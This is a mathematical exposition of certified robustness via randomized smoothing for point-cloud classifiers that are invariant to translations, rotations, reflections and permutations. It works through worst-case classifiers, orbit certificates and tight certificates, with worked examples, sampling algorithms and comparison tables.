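Without the invariance condition, the Neyman-Pearson lemma solves the problem when applied to the distribution of representatives. The worst-case classifier therefore adds whole orbits in order of their density ratio until its probability around X reaches p.

The best possible certificate requires the density of each representative, which combines the noise density over its whole orbit. Schuchardt and Günnemann write each noisy cloud Z as a representative S moved by a group element t, change variables from Z to (S, t), and integrate over t. The change of variables introduces a volume factor, which is 1 for translations. For rotations in the plane, it is the first point's distance from the origin, because a small turn moves a distant point further than a near one. The factor depends only on S, so it is the same for noise around X and X′ and cancels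 in the ratio of the two densities.

What remains is an integral over the group with respect to the Haar measure η, which is the uniform way to average over a group: a set of transformations keeps its weight when we compose all its members with one fixed transformation. For rotations in the plane, this means that all angles count equally. Define

β_X(Z) = ∫ exp( −‖t∘Z − X‖² / (2σ²) ) dη(t),

and define β_X′ in the same way with X′ in place of X. The worst-case classifier returns y* on Z exactly when

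β_X′(Z) / β_X(Z) ≤ κ,

where the threshold κ makes its probability of y* around X equal to p. Its probability of y* around X′ is m.

Without a symmetry, there is no integral, and the ratio of the two Gaussian densities gives the half-space of the black-box proof. With a symmetry, the classifier compares how well Z matches X′, averaged over all transformed versions of Z, with the average match to X. Replacing Z by s∘Z, for a fixed s in the group, only reorders the terms of each integral, so the classifier is invariant, as every candidate must be. Averaging over a group is also a standard way to build invariant models, but Schuchardt and Günnemann remark that here it follows from the invariance constraint alone.

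Their theorem has a shorter kernel inside the integral, exp(⟨t∘Z, X⟩/σ²). To see when we may use it, expand the square in the full density:

−‖t∘Z − X‖² = −‖t∘Z‖² + 2⟨t∘Z, X⟩ − ‖X‖².

The last term does not depend on Z, so we can absorb it into the threshold κ. Rotations preserve the norm of a cloud, so ‖t∘Z‖² = ‖Z‖². This term therefore factors out of the integral and cancels in the ratio, leaving only the inner product for rotations.

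Translations change the norm. If t adds a vector b to every row, then ⟨t∘Z, X⟩ = ⟨Z, X⟩ + N(b·X̄), where X̄ is the average row of X. The integral of exp(N(b·X̄)/σ²) over all vectors b is infinite, even when X̄ is zero, since the integrand then equals 1 everywhere. The ratio of two such integrals is therefore undefined. With the full density the integral converges, because the density becomes very small as the cloud moves far from X. The theorem as printed covers translations too, and its appendix wrongly drops the squared term when checking that case. The translation certificate is unaffected because its own proof integrates the full density. Combined rotations and translations also need the full density.

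To apply the result to a group, one has to compute the integrals, find κ, and evaluate the probability around X′. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove the theorem for translations in any dimension, and for rotations with or without translations in two and three dimensions. They leave reflections and permutations open but think the method could apply to them.

For a finite group the integral becomes a sum, which has N! terms for permutations. Permutations preserve the norm, so the shorter kernel applies. The sum is then the permanent of an N × N table whose entry in row n and column m is exp(⟨Z_n, X_m⟩/σ²), where Z_n and X_m are rows n and m of the two clouds. A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs, and nobody knows an efficient exact algorithm for it. For 1,024 points, one would have to approximate it and account for the approximation error in the certificate. No later work appears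 to have derived tight certificates for these or other groups.

### The translation certificate

For translations, every step has an exact solution. Write C(A) for the cloud A after subtracting its average row from every row. Then

m = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖C(Δ)‖/σ ).

This is the black-box bound with ‖C(Δ)‖ in place of ‖Δ‖.

The quickest derivation represents each cloud by its translated copy whose rows average to zero, so γ(Z) = C(Z). Clouds whose rows average to zero form a linear subspace with (N − 1)D dimensions, D fewer than the full input space, and C projects each cloud perpendicularly onto it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction keeps that standard deviation in every direction of the subspace after projection. So C(Z) is an ordinary noisy copy of C(X) within this subspace.

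The translation-invariant classifiers are exactly the functions of C(Z). Minimizing over them is therefore the black-box problem in the smaller space, where the centre of the noise moves from C(X) to C(X′), a distance of ‖C(X′) − C(X)‖ = ‖C(Δ)‖. The exact black-box solution does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it gives the formula above.

The argument also shows that centring the noise before adding it to the cloud would not change the vote probabilities, because an invariant g gives the same output either way.

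Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state the Gaussian bound directly for noise that lies in a flat subspace, and note that it still holds when any fixed projection is applied after the noise. Their main subject is a similar-looking step that breaks the bound, which is to discard some of the noisy copies and count votes only among the rest. For example, suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the classifier returns one class below −1 and another above 1, while the procedure discards everything in between. At the input −0.1, the first class gets about 57.6% of the remaining votes. Substituting this share into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Centring is safe because it keeps every noisy copy and treats each one in the same way around X and X′. The bound may fail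 for a procedure that drops noisy clouds on which the network is unsure.

Schuchardt and Günnemann reach the same formula with a longer derivation. They choose representatives by subtracting the first row from every row, so the remaining N − 1 rows contain the differences Z_n − Z₁. Each difference has variance 2σ² in every coordinate because it combines the noise of two points. Any two differences share the noise of the first point, so their covariance in each coordinate is σ². Each coordinate of the representative therefore has a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix σ²(I + J), where I is the identity and J is the all-ones matrix, both of size N − 1.

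The noise is now correlated and no longer the same in all directions. A change of coordinates makes it even again, as in the proof of *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, and because one can undo this change, the bound stays exact. It becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ),

where δ lists the changes in the differences and Σ is their covariance. The inverse of I + J is I − J/N. Multiplying out the quadratic form then leaves, for each coordinate, the sum of squared entries of Δ after subtracting their average. Adding these sums over all coordinates gives ‖C(Δ)‖²/σ².

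An example with three points on a line shows why the correlation matters. If only the third point moves, by 0.3, the differences of the second and third points from the first change by 0 and 0.3. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.3²/2 = 0.045 for σ²δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, but the correct value is 0.3² × 2/3 = 0.06. Centring gives the same value, since the changes (0, 0, 0.3) become (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2), whose squares sum to 0.06. Using a different reference point would not change the result.

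For translations, ‖C(Δ)‖ is also the aligned distance, so the orbit bound equals m. The orbit certificate is already the best possible gray-box certificate for translation invariance.

This works because the orbits are parallel copies of one flat set. Any two orbits are the same distance apart everywhere, and grouping the noise by orbit gives another Gaussian. Rotation orbits are curved and differ in size, and the orbit certificate is not tight for them.

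The short derivation applies beyond point clouds, whenever the symmetry consists of adding any vector from a fixed linear subspace. For example, if an image classifier starts by subtracting the average brightness, brightening all pixels equally has no effect, and the tight certificate ignores the average of Δ over the pixels. Clipping pixel values to a fixed range before the subtraction would destroy this symmetry.

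### The two points on a line again

Return to X = (0, 1) and X′ = (3, 4.2), whose aligned distance is 0.141. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8,

m = Φ(0.842 − 0.141/0.5) = Φ(0.559) ≈ 0.71.

Every translation-invariant classifier that returns y* with probability 0.8 around X returns it with probability at least 0.71 around X′. The black-box bound at the same X′ is Φ(0.842 − 8.77), or about 10⁻¹⁵. (With the sampled lower bound of 0.787 in place of p, m is 0.70.)

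We can write down the classifier that attains 0.71. A translation-invariant classifier of two points on a line can use only the gap between them. The gap is 1 in X and 1.2 in X′, and adding noise makes it normally distributed around these values with standard deviation 0.5 × √2 = 0.707. Since X′ has the larger gap, the worst-case classifier returns y* when the noisy gap is below a threshold. A threshold of 1 + 0.842 × 0.707 = 1.595 gives y* probability 0.8 around X and 0.71 around X′.

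The same classifier shows that the certificate cannot extend past a gap of 1.595. At that gap, the noisy gap is equally likely to fall on either side of the classifier's boundary, so the vote is tied. At a gap of 1.7, the classifier returns y* with probability 0.44, so the other class wins. For gaps below 1, the worst case is a different classifier, which returns y* only when the gap it sees is above 0.405. The orbit certificate covers gaps from 0.405 to 1.595, and together these two classifiers show that no certificate can cover a gap outside that range.

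### What a stronger guarantee would need

The tight certificate is the same for every invariant model with the same p, however robust the model is. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the same point about black-box bounds.

The classifier that returns y* for gaps below 1.595 and one that returns y* for gaps between 0.094 and 1.906 are both translation-invariant, and both return y* with probability 0.8 around X. At X′, the second classifier returns y* with probability 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the first, and y* remains its majority output up to a gap of about 1.90. Its certificate still stops at 1.595 because the certificate uses only p and invariance, which are the same for both classifiers.

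Additional information can distinguish the two classifiers. The second classifier's probability of y* has zero gradient at X, because its two boundaries are equally far from the gap of 1. The second-order certificates of Levine and colleagues use this gradient. Since the translation problem is ordinary smoothing in a smaller space, their method should carry over with ‖C(Δ)‖ in place of ‖Δ‖. If the gradient is known to be zero, the largest certified gap would rise from 1.595 to about 1.90, where the second classifier fails.

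The runner-up probability q helps in the same way. With q = 0.05, the certificate covers gaps up to 1.88. Using q can improve on the tight certificate because that certificate is the best possible only when p is all we know about the votes.

Knowing a further symmetry can also strengthen the certificate, by an amount that depends on the input. Suppose the classifier also ignores the order of the two points, so it can use the size of the gap but not its sign. For X = (0, 1), this changes the bound at X′ only in the fourth decimal, because noise rarely produces a reversed pair with a gap above 1.595. Now let both points of X lie at 0. With p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier returns y* when the size of the gap is below 0.906, and y* keeps its majority until the points of X′ are 0.90 apart. The orbit certificate stops at 0.595, because swapping the points of X′ brings it no closer to X. So the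 orbit certificate, which is tight for translations alone, is not tight for translations and permutations together.

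## The stronger certificate for rotations

The orbit certificate is the best possible one for translations, but not for rotations. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that if the perturbed input X′ is not itself a rotation of X, and p is neither 0 nor 1, then

m > Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖X′Rᵀ − X‖/σ )  for every rotation matrix R.

As before, m is the lowest probability of y* at X′ among all invariant classifiers that return y* with probability at least p around X. The right side is the orbit bound when R is the rotation that brings X′ closest to X. So m, the tight bound, is higher than the orbit bound at every such X′. When X′ is a rotation of X, both bounds equal p.

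The tight certificate therefore covers more inputs. At the edge of the orbit certificate's region, the aligned distance is r and the orbit bound is exactly one half, so m is above one half. Since m changes continuously with X′, the tight certificate also covers a margin beyond the edge. It also increases the certified radius, which the orbit certificate could not do. The points at distance r from X form a closed and bounded set, and m is above one half at all of them, so a slightly larger ball around X is also certified. The margin can be wide when the cloud is small compared with the noise, but it is tiny for most real point clouds.

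### Why a half-space cannot be the worst case

The proof compares the black-box bound, which is the minimum over all classifiers, with m, the minimum over invariant ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that a half-space attains the black-box minimum. In 1951, George Dantzig and Abraham Wald proved the converse, that any other classifier that attains it agrees with the half-space except on a set of probability zero. If no half-space is rotation-invariant, then no invariant classifier attains the black-box minimum, so m is strictly greater than the black-box bound.

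A half-space consists of all clouds Z with ⟨W, Z⟩ < c, for some nonzero matrix W and number c. In the plane, a half turn sends Z to −Z. If ⟨W, Z⟩ < −|c|, then Z lies inside the half-space and −Z lies outside it. Such clouds have positive probability under Gaussian noise, so changing the half-space classifier on a set of probability zero cannot make it rotation-invariant. The same argument works in every even dimension, because flipping all signs is a rotation there.

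In three dimensions, flipping all signs is a reflection, so the proof uses a half turn about one axis, which keeps one column of Z and flips the signs of the other two. W has at least one nonzero column, and we choose the axis so that the half turn flips the matching column of Z. Then ⟨W, Z⟩ = a + b, where a comes from the column that stays and b from the two that flip, and the half turn changes this sum to a − b. Any cloud with a between 0 and 1 and b below −1 − |c| starts inside the half-space and ends up outside.

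An invariant classifier has the same class probabilities at X′ and at X′Rᵀ, so the argument gives the strict inequality for every R at once.

The argument for rotations fails for translations, because some half-spaces are translation-invariant. If the rows of W sum to zero, shifting all points by the same vector does not change ⟨W, Z⟩. After the best shift, the rows of Δ sum to zero, so the worst-case classifier for the black-box certificate at the aligned input is already translation-invariant.

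### The worst-case classifier in the plane

The worst-case invariant classifier compares how well Z matches X′ and X on average over all rotations. In the plane, this average has a closed form. Let X⊥ be the cloud X after a clockwise quarter turn, and let R(ω) be the counter-clockwise rotation by the angle ω. Then

⟨ZR(ω)ᵀ, X⟩ = a cos ω + b sin ω,  with a = ⟨Z, X⟩ and b = ⟨Z, X⊥⟩.

A sum of this kind is a single cosine wave with height √(a² + b²). The average of exp(⟨ZR(ω)ᵀ, X⟩/σ²) over all angles is therefore

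I₀( √(a² + b²)/σ² ),

where I₀(z) is the average of exp(z cos α) over a full turn of α. Mathematicians call I₀ the modified Bessel function of the first kind and order 0. It equals 1 at z = 0 and grows almost exponentially.

The height √(a² + b²) is the largest inner product between X and any rotation of Z. The worst-case classifier returns y* on Z when the ratio of the two I₀ values is at most κ, which roughly means that the best match between Z and X′ over all rotations is weak enough compared with the best match between Z and X.

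The smallest example is a cloud with a single point at (1, 0), σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8. A rotation-invariant classifier can use only the point's distance from the origin. If the adversary moves the point outward, the ratio increases with the noisy point's distance from the origin, so the worst-case classifier returns y* inside a disc around the origin. The disc needs a radius of 1.524 to contain 80% of the noise around (1, 0). The black-box worst-case classifier instead returns y* in the half-plane to the left of x = 1.421.

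The orbit certificate stops at (1.421, 0), where the half-plane contains 50% of the noise. The disc contains 51.3% there, so y* still has a majority. If the adversary moves the point inward, the worst-case classifier returns y* outside a disc of radius 0.736. That region contains 54.9% of the noise at (0.579, 0), where the orbit certificate stops on this side. The tight certificate extends until these two shares fall to one half, so it covers distances from the origin of 0.496 to 1.438, compared with 0.579 to 1.421 for the orbit certificate. The certified radius rises from 0.421 to 0.438.

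### Four numbers in place of the whole cloud

For a general cloud, the two I₀ values depend on four inner products of Z with fixed matrices. Schuchardt and Günnemann collect them, divided by σ², in a vector q. Since q is a linear function of Gaussian noise, it has a four-dimensional normal distribution, however many points the cloud has. Its means and covariances depend on the clean norm ‖X‖, the perturbation norm ‖Δ‖ and two further inner products:

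ε₁ = ⟨X, Δ⟩ and ε₂ = ⟨X⊥, Δ⟩.

ε₁ measures how far Δ enlarges the cloud, and ε₂ measures how far Δ turns it clockwise. Enlarging the cloud by 10% gives ε₁ = 0.1‖X‖² and ε₂ = 0. Turning it clockwise by a small angle θ gives ε₂ ≈ θ‖X‖² and leaves ε₁ close to 0.

The table lists the means and variances, each multiplied by σ². X′⊥ is X′ after a clockwise quarter turn.

| Entry of q | Inner product | Mean around X′ | Mean around X | Variance |
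|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | ⟨Z, X′⟩ | ‖X‖² + 2ε₁ + ‖Δ‖² | ‖X‖² + ε₁ | ‖X‖² + 2ε₁ + ‖Δ‖² |
| q₂ | ⟨Z, X′⊥⟩ | 0 | −ε₂ | ‖X‖² + 2ε₁ + ‖Δ‖² |
| q₃ | ⟨Z, X⟩ | ‖X‖² + ε₁ | ‖X‖² | ‖X‖² |
| q₄ | ⟨Z, X⊥⟩ | ε₂ | 0 | ‖X‖² |

The covariance between two entries, also multiplied by σ², is the inner product of their fixed matrices. It is ‖X‖² + ε₁ between q₁ and q₃ and between q₂ and q₄, ε₂ between q₁ and q₄, −ε₂ between q₂ and q₃, and 0 for the remaining pairs. The certificate is then

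m = Pr[ I₀(√(q₁² + q₂²)) / I₀(√(q₃² + q₄²)) ≤ κ ] for q drawn around X′,

where κ makes the same probability equal to p for q drawn around X. Doubling σ, X and Δ together leaves the distribution of q unchanged, so only the sizes relative to σ matter.

For the cloud with points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which moved to (0, 1.1) and (0, −1) in an earlier example, ‖X‖² = 2, ‖Δ‖² = 4.21, ε₁ = −2 and ε₂ = −2.1. The means times σ² are (2.21, 0, 0, −2.1) around X′ and (0, 2.1, 2, 0) around X. The same numbers give the aligned distance, whose square is

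‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2√( (‖X‖² + ε₁)² + ε₂² ) = 2.21 + 2 − 4.2 = 0.01,

as the singular value decomposition gave before.

One of the four parameters is redundant. Rotating X′ does not change m, so we can turn X′ to its best alignment with X, which makes ε₂ zero. The certificate then depends on ‖X‖/σ, the aligned distance divided by σ, and ε₁/σ². The orbit certificate uses only the aligned distance, so it gives the same result for a perturbation that enlarges the cloud and one that shrinks it by the same amount, although the one-point example shows that the two cases differ.

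### Computing the certificate by sampling

Neither κ nor m has a closed formula. Schuchardt and Günnemann estimate both by Monte Carlo sampling and arrange the errors so that the final number can only be too low. A lower p gives a lower κ, and a lower κ gives a lower probability of y* around X′. (Their appendix calls these relations decreasing, but the procedure treats them correctly as increasing.) The algorithm has three steps:

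1. Compute a lower bound on p from noisy copies of X, as in ordinary smoothing, using the Clopper-Pearson bound for proportions.
2. Draw many vectors q from the normal distribution around X, compute the ratio of I₀ values for each, and sort the ratios. Take as the lower bound on κ the largest ratio in the list for which a binomial test still shows that at most a share p of the distribution lies below it.
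3. Draw new vectors q from the normal distribution around X′, count how often the ratio is at most this bound on κ, and compute a lower bound on m from the count. If it exceeds one half, the prediction at X′ is certified.

Suppose the lower bound on p is 0.787 and step 2 uses 10,000 draws. The natural estimate of κ is the 7,870th smallest ratio, but to be 99.95% sure of not overestimating κ, the algorithm must use about the 7,735th. In step 3, with another 10,000 draws, the lower bound is about 0.017 below the observed share when that share is near one half. These margins erase an advantage as small as the one in the one-point example, 51.3% against 50%.

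More draws reduce the loss and add little computation, because only step 1 runs the neural network. On an Intel Xeon processor, 100,000 samples took 0.59 seconds per confidence bound. One can also run the orbit test and accept X′ if either test passes. The orbit test needs only the bound on p, so it doesn't increase the probability of error.

The three bounds have to hold at the same time. Schuchardt and Günnemann use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, computing the bounds at error levels α, α/2 and α/3, and state a total error of α. Holm's method was designed for hypothesis tests ranked by their p-values. Here the levels are fixed in advance and any one bound can fail while the others hold, so the error probabilities add up to 11α/6. With α = 0.001, the guaranteed confidence is about 99.82% instead of 99.9%. Using α/3 for each bound restores the stated confidence and lowers the bound on p in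 the example by only about 0.001.

The 99.9% confidence also covers less than it does for the orbit certificate, because it applies to one X′ at a time. The bound on p applies to every X′, but κ and m depend on X′, so steps 2 and 3 need new draws for each perturbed input.

An implementation also has to avoid overflow. For a cloud of norm 10 and σ = 0.1, the arguments of I₀ are near 10,000, and I₀ of such numbers is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Comparing logarithms avoids the problem.

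### Rotations in three dimensions

A rotation in three dimensions has three angles, and the average over all of them has no convenient closed form. Schuchardt and Günnemann write each rotation as successive turns about the z, y and x axes. One of the three integrals again gives I₀, which leaves

β_X(Z) ∝ ∫∫ cos ω₂ · exp(χ₃) · I₀( √(χ₁² + χ₂²) ) dω₂ dω₃.

Here χ₁, χ₂ and χ₃ are weighted sums of the entries of XᵀZ/σ², with weights that depend on the angles ω₂ and ω₃. The factor cos ω₂ corrects for the fact that equal steps in the angles do not cover equal shares of all rotations. Schuchardt and Günnemann evaluate the double integral numerically using Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature with degree 20 for each angle. This method approximates the integral by a weighted sum of the integrand over a fixed grid of angles.

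The sampling algorithm is otherwise the same. The integral depends on Z only through the 3 × 3 matrix XᵀZ, and the integral for X′ only through X′ᵀZ, so each sample needs 18 normally distributed numbers instead of the points of Z. The appendix on 3D rotations gives 16 because it sets one entry of each matrix to zero, but this would in general change the integral. Its formulas use all nine entries of each matrix, and the appendix on combined rotations and translations gives 18.

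The numerical integration makes the certificate slower to compute. With 10,000 samples for κ and 10,000 for the final probability, a certificate took 6.3 seconds on average in three dimensions, compared with 0.05 seconds in the plane. The black-box and translation certificates took less than a millisecond. Drawing 11,000 samples from the three networks on ModelNet40 took between 1.4 and 24.9 seconds on an A100 graphics card, and the same samples can be reused for every X′.

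Numerical integration introduces an error that the confidence bounds do not cover and that can make the estimate of m too high. If the ratio is slightly wrong, the algorithm evaluates a classifier that is not quite the worst one, and any other invariant classifier with the same p has a probability of y* around X′ that is at least m. A fixed grid of angles is riskiest when the noise is small. For a cloud of norm 19.17 and σ = 0.1, nearly all of the integral comes from rotations within about one degree of the best match, which a coarse grid can miss.

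One can reduce the double integral to a single one, a simplification that Schuchardt and Günnemann do not use. Compute the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ of XᵀZ/σ², and give s₃ a minus sign if the determinant is negative. Writing a rotation as a turn about one axis, a tilt, and another turn about the first axis gives

β_X(Z) = ½ ∫ I₀( ½(s₁ + s₂)(1 + u) ) · I₀( ½(s₁ − s₂)(1 − u) ) · exp(s₃u) du,

where u is the cosine of the tilt and runs from −1 to 1. When the integrand has a sharp peak, it is easier to place grid points well on a line than over two angles.

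### Adding translations

For a classifier invariant under both rotations and translations, the tight certificate is the rotation certificate applied to X and X′ after centring each cloud by subtracting its average point. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove this by integrating over the translation first.

The geometric argument for translations gives the same result, since centring leaves ordinary Gaussian noise in the subspace of centred clouds. Rotating a centred cloud leaves it centred, so the problem reduces to the rotation problem in this smaller space. The same formulas apply there because the certificate depends on norms and inner products but not on the dimension of the space.

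The strict inequality also carries over. For a cloud with at least two points, no half-space within the subspace is rotation-invariant, so the tight certificate is strictly stronger than the orbit certificate whenever X′ is not a rotated and shifted copy of X.

Centring also reduces the norm that enters the certificate. For example, a cloud with points (10, 0) and (11, 0) has norm 14.9 before centring and 0.71 after. If the classifier is invariant only under rotations about the origin, the certificate uses the norm of 14.9, which is large compared with σ = 0.5. If the classifier is also invariant under translations, the certificate can use 0.71, which is close to σ.

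### Comparing the two most likely classes

So far, y* had to keep more than half of the vote. If we also use the runner-up's probability at X, written q (not the vector q), y* only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. This version of the certificate holds if a lower bound on the probability of y* at X′ exceeds an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up at X′.

The upper bound comes from the same lemma, with the order reversed. Among all invariant classifiers that return the runner-up with probability at most q around X, the one that returns it most often around X′ does so where the density ratio is at or above a threshold. For translations, the maximum is

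Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖C(Δ)‖/σ ).

Comparing it with the lower bound gives the condition ‖C(Δ)‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the appendix of Schuchardt and Günnemann, the black-box version of this condition uses the probabilities at X′. This is a misprint, because a certificate is meant to avoid sampling there. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, gives the black-box radius with the probabilities at the clean input, using a lower confidence bound for the top class and an upper one for the runner-up.

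The tight rotation certificate requires a second run of the sampling algorithm for the runner-up. This run starts from an upper bound on q, finds the threshold that the ratio exceeds with probability equal to that bound around X, and computes an upper bound on the probability that the ratio exceeds the threshold around X′. The threshold estimate must still err on the low side, because a lower threshold gives the runner-up more of the vote around X′. Six confidence bounds now have to hold at once, so each gets an error level of α/6.

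Both bounds depend on the same ratio, so one classifier can attain both. It returns y* where the ratio is low, the runner-up where it is high, and other classes in between. Comparing the bounds therefore does not weaken the certificate, provided there are enough other classes that the middle region can be split without making any of them more likely than the runner-up.

### Reflections, permutations and other missing cases

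The published tight certificates do not cover reflections, permutations, combinations that include either, or rotations in four or more dimensions. The rest of this section derives what the missing certificates would look like. This derivation is not in the paper by Schuchardt and Günnemann.

By the half-space argument, the orbit certificate is tight at X′ exactly when the black-box worst-case classifier for the best-aligned input is itself invariant.

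| Symmetry | Invariant half-spaces | Where the orbit certificate is tight | Published tight certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | rows of W sum to zero | everywhere | closed formula |
| Rotation | none | only at rotations of X | 2D and 3D, by sampling |
| Reflection in one fixed mirror | rows of W parallel to the mirror | where, after alignment, points have moved only parallel to the mirror | none |
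| Permutation | all rows of W equal | at reordered and shifted copies of X | none |

For example, suppose a permutation-invariant classifier receives a cloud with every point moved 0.01 to the right. The worst-case half-space depends only on the cloud's centre, so reordering the points does not change it, and no bound can be better than the orbit bound. If only one point has moved, a better bound exists.

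To find the better bound, we start from the fact that an invariant classifier returns y* with the same probability under Gaussian noise around X as around t∘X, for every t in the group. We can therefore replace the Gaussian density around X with its average over the whole orbit without changing any invariant classifier's probabilities, and do the same for X′. If we then drop the invariance condition, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives a solution that thresholds the ratio of the two averaged densities. Both averages are invariant, so the solution is too, and dropping the condition does not loosen the bound. This proof does not require a canonical map, and it covers every finite group of distance-preserving transformations, as well as rotations and reflections in any number of dimensions. It does not cover translations, because no uniform average exists over an infinite range of shifts.

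Reflections add little work. Every distance-preserving linear map is either a rotation or a fixed reflection F followed by a rotation, so the average becomes the sum of two integrals,

β_X(Z) + β_X(ZF).

In the plane, with s₁ ≥ s₂ the singular values of XᵀZ/σ², the sum is proportional to

I₀(s₁ + s₂) + I₀(s₁ − s₂),

and one of the terms corresponds to the best rotation and the other to the best mirrored pose. The sampling algorithm would draw from an eight-dimensional normal distribution instead of a four-dimensional one. In three dimensions, F can flip all signs, so the second integral is the first one evaluated at −Z. The samples would keep their 18 dimensions, and the integration would cost about twice as much.

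Schuchardt and Günnemann tested two models that also ignore reflections. The rotation certificate is valid for these models, but it is not the best possible given all their known symmetries.

Permutations are much harder, because the average is the permanent from the previous section, a sum over all N! orderings of the points. With two points on a line, the sum simplifies to

2 · exp( (z₁ + z₂)(x₁ + x₂)/(2σ²) ) · cosh( (z₁ − z₂)(x₁ − x₂)/(2σ²) ).

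The exponential depends on the centre of the pair, as in ordinary smoothing. The cosh is even, so it depends on the size of the gap but not on which point comes first. With ten points, the sum has 3.6 million terms. The best exact methods for general matrices still take roughly twice as long for each additional point.

Randomized algorithms can approximate the permanent of a matrix with positive entries. But like coarse numerical integration, an approximation yields a classifier that is not quite the worst one, so the resulting bound can be too high.

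A bound that uses only part of the symmetry is still valid, because a classifier that ignores the order of all points also ignores the order within fixed groups, for example 128 groups of eight neighbouring points. The minimum over all classifiers with this smaller symmetry is therefore at most m. With these groups, the permanent becomes a product of 128 permanents of 8 × 8 matrices, each a sum of 40,320 terms, or fewer with a better method. The bound is never worse than the orbit bound if one first reorders X′ to match X as closely as possible. Nobody appears to have tested whether the improvement is worth the computation.

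In later work, the certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues for PointNet and DGCNN appears to come closest. It measures changes after the best pairing of points. With noise levels between 0.05 and 0.25, they certified some predictions up to a distance of 0.8 while keeping relatively high accuracy. Their certificate is orbit-based, so the permutation symmetry does not help in the search for the worst-case classifier.

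## How much the stronger rotation certificate gains

The tight rotation certificate always covers more inputs than the orbit certificate, but the proof does not show how many more. Schuchardt and Günnemann measured the difference first without a network, by computing both certificates over a range of cloud sizes and perturbations, and then on point cloud classifiers.

### The probability a certificate needs

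The measure is p_min, the lowest class probability at which a certificate still covers a given X′. A lower p_min means a stronger certificate. Since p_min depends on the noise, the cloud and the perturbation but not on a classifier, certificates can be compared without training a model.

For the two simpler certificates, p_min follows directly from the radius. The black-box certificate requires p above Φ(‖Δ‖/σ), and the orbit certificate requires p above Φ(d/σ), where d is the aligned distance. If σ = 0.5 and the adversary moves the cloud by ‖Δ‖ = 0.5, leaving d = 0.1 after the best rotation, p_min is 0.84 for the black-box certificate and 0.58 for the orbit certificate.

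Running the sampling algorithm in reverse gives p_min for the tight certificate. At p = p_min, the worst-case classifier returns y* on exactly half of the noisy copies of X′, so the threshold κ is the median of the ratio of I₀ values over those copies. The value of p_min is then the share of noisy copies of X whose ratio is at most κ.

### Enlarging a very small cloud

The clearest test is adversarial scaling, where the adversary multiplies every coordinate by the same factor. The orbit certificate is no better than the black-box one against such a change. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's example, with σ = 0.5, ‖X‖ = 0.01 and p = 0.8, the orbit certificate covers changes up to a norm of about 0.4, and the tight certificate covers changes up to 0.73.

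One can check this figure by hand, because scaling in the plane reduces to the one-point example of the previous section. If X′ is an enlarged copy of X, the worst-case classifier depends only on √(a² + b²), the best match between Z and any rotation of X. Dividing this by ‖X‖ gives the distance from the origin of a single noisy point that starts at distance ‖X‖, so the number of points in the cloud does not matter. The worst-case classifier returns y* when the noisy point lies inside a disc around the origin.

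With ‖X‖ close to 0, the disc needs a radius of 0.90 to hold 80% of the noise. The vote ties when the enlarged cloud's norm reaches 0.73, a change of 0.72, which is within 0.01 of the published figure. The orbit certificate instead assumes a half-plane whose edge is only 0.42 from the starting point, so it would need p = 0.93 instead of 0.8 to certify a change of 0.72.

The same calculation for larger clouds, still with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, gives these limits on ‖Δ‖:

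| ‖X‖ | Orbit certificate | Tight certificate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.06% |

When the cloud's norm ‖X‖ is many times σ, the gain is roughly σ²/(4‖X‖²) of the radius, so multiplying the norm by ten divides this fraction by about a hundred.

The first row, where X has norm 0.01, probably has little practical use. Any other cloud of that norm lies within 0.02 of X, and by the black-box bound, a class with probability 0.8 at X has probability at least 0.79 there. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the same class for every cloud of that size. More generally, if it returns different classes at X and Y, each with probability at least p, then X and Y are at least 2σΦ⁻¹(p) apart, so at least one of them has norm σΦ⁻¹(p) or more. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, that norm is 0.42, which is close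 to the second row of the table. The gains are largest for clouds with smaller norms, which the classifier cannot reliably tell apart.

### Why the gap closes

Schuchardt and Günnemann also found in their parameter study that the gap closes as ‖X‖ grows relative to σ. A rough geometric argument explains why. In the plane, the orbit of X under rotation is a circle of radius ‖X‖ in the input space. Noise of size σ reaches only a short piece of this circle, which bends away from a straight line by about σ²/(2‖X‖). The bend is 0.125, a quarter of the noise level, for σ = 0.5 and ‖X‖ = 1, but only 0.002 for σ = 0.2 and ‖X‖ = 10.

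When the orbit's curvature is negligible, a small rotation approximately adds a multiple of one fixed matrix, the point cloud rotated by a quarter turn. The orbit certificate is already the best possible for symmetries of this kind, such as translations. This argument is a heuristic, since the orbit is never exactly straight and the strict inequality always holds.

In three dimensions, the norm of the whole cloud can be misleading, because turning an object about an axis traces a circle whose radius depends only on how far the points lie from that axis. For example, if a pencil-shaped cloud has 1,024 points, each 0.005 from its long axis, turning it about that axis gives a circle of radius 0.16, however long the pencil is. A noise level of σ = 0.25 is larger than this radius, so the tight certificate could still gain noticeably on changes to the pencil's thickness. The object would have to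 be very thin, though, since at a distance of 0.1 from the axis the radius is already 3.2.

For large clouds, the remaining benefit of rotation invariance lies near pure rotations. Fix ‖X‖ and ‖Δ‖ in the plane and vary ε₁ and ε₂, which measure how far Δ enlarges and turns the cloud. The possible pairs fill a disc of radius ‖X‖‖Δ‖. Enlarging and shrinking lie at its right and left ends, and pure rotations are the two boundary points with

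ε₁ = −‖Δ‖²/2 and ε₂ = ±‖Δ‖√(‖X‖² − ‖Δ‖²/4).

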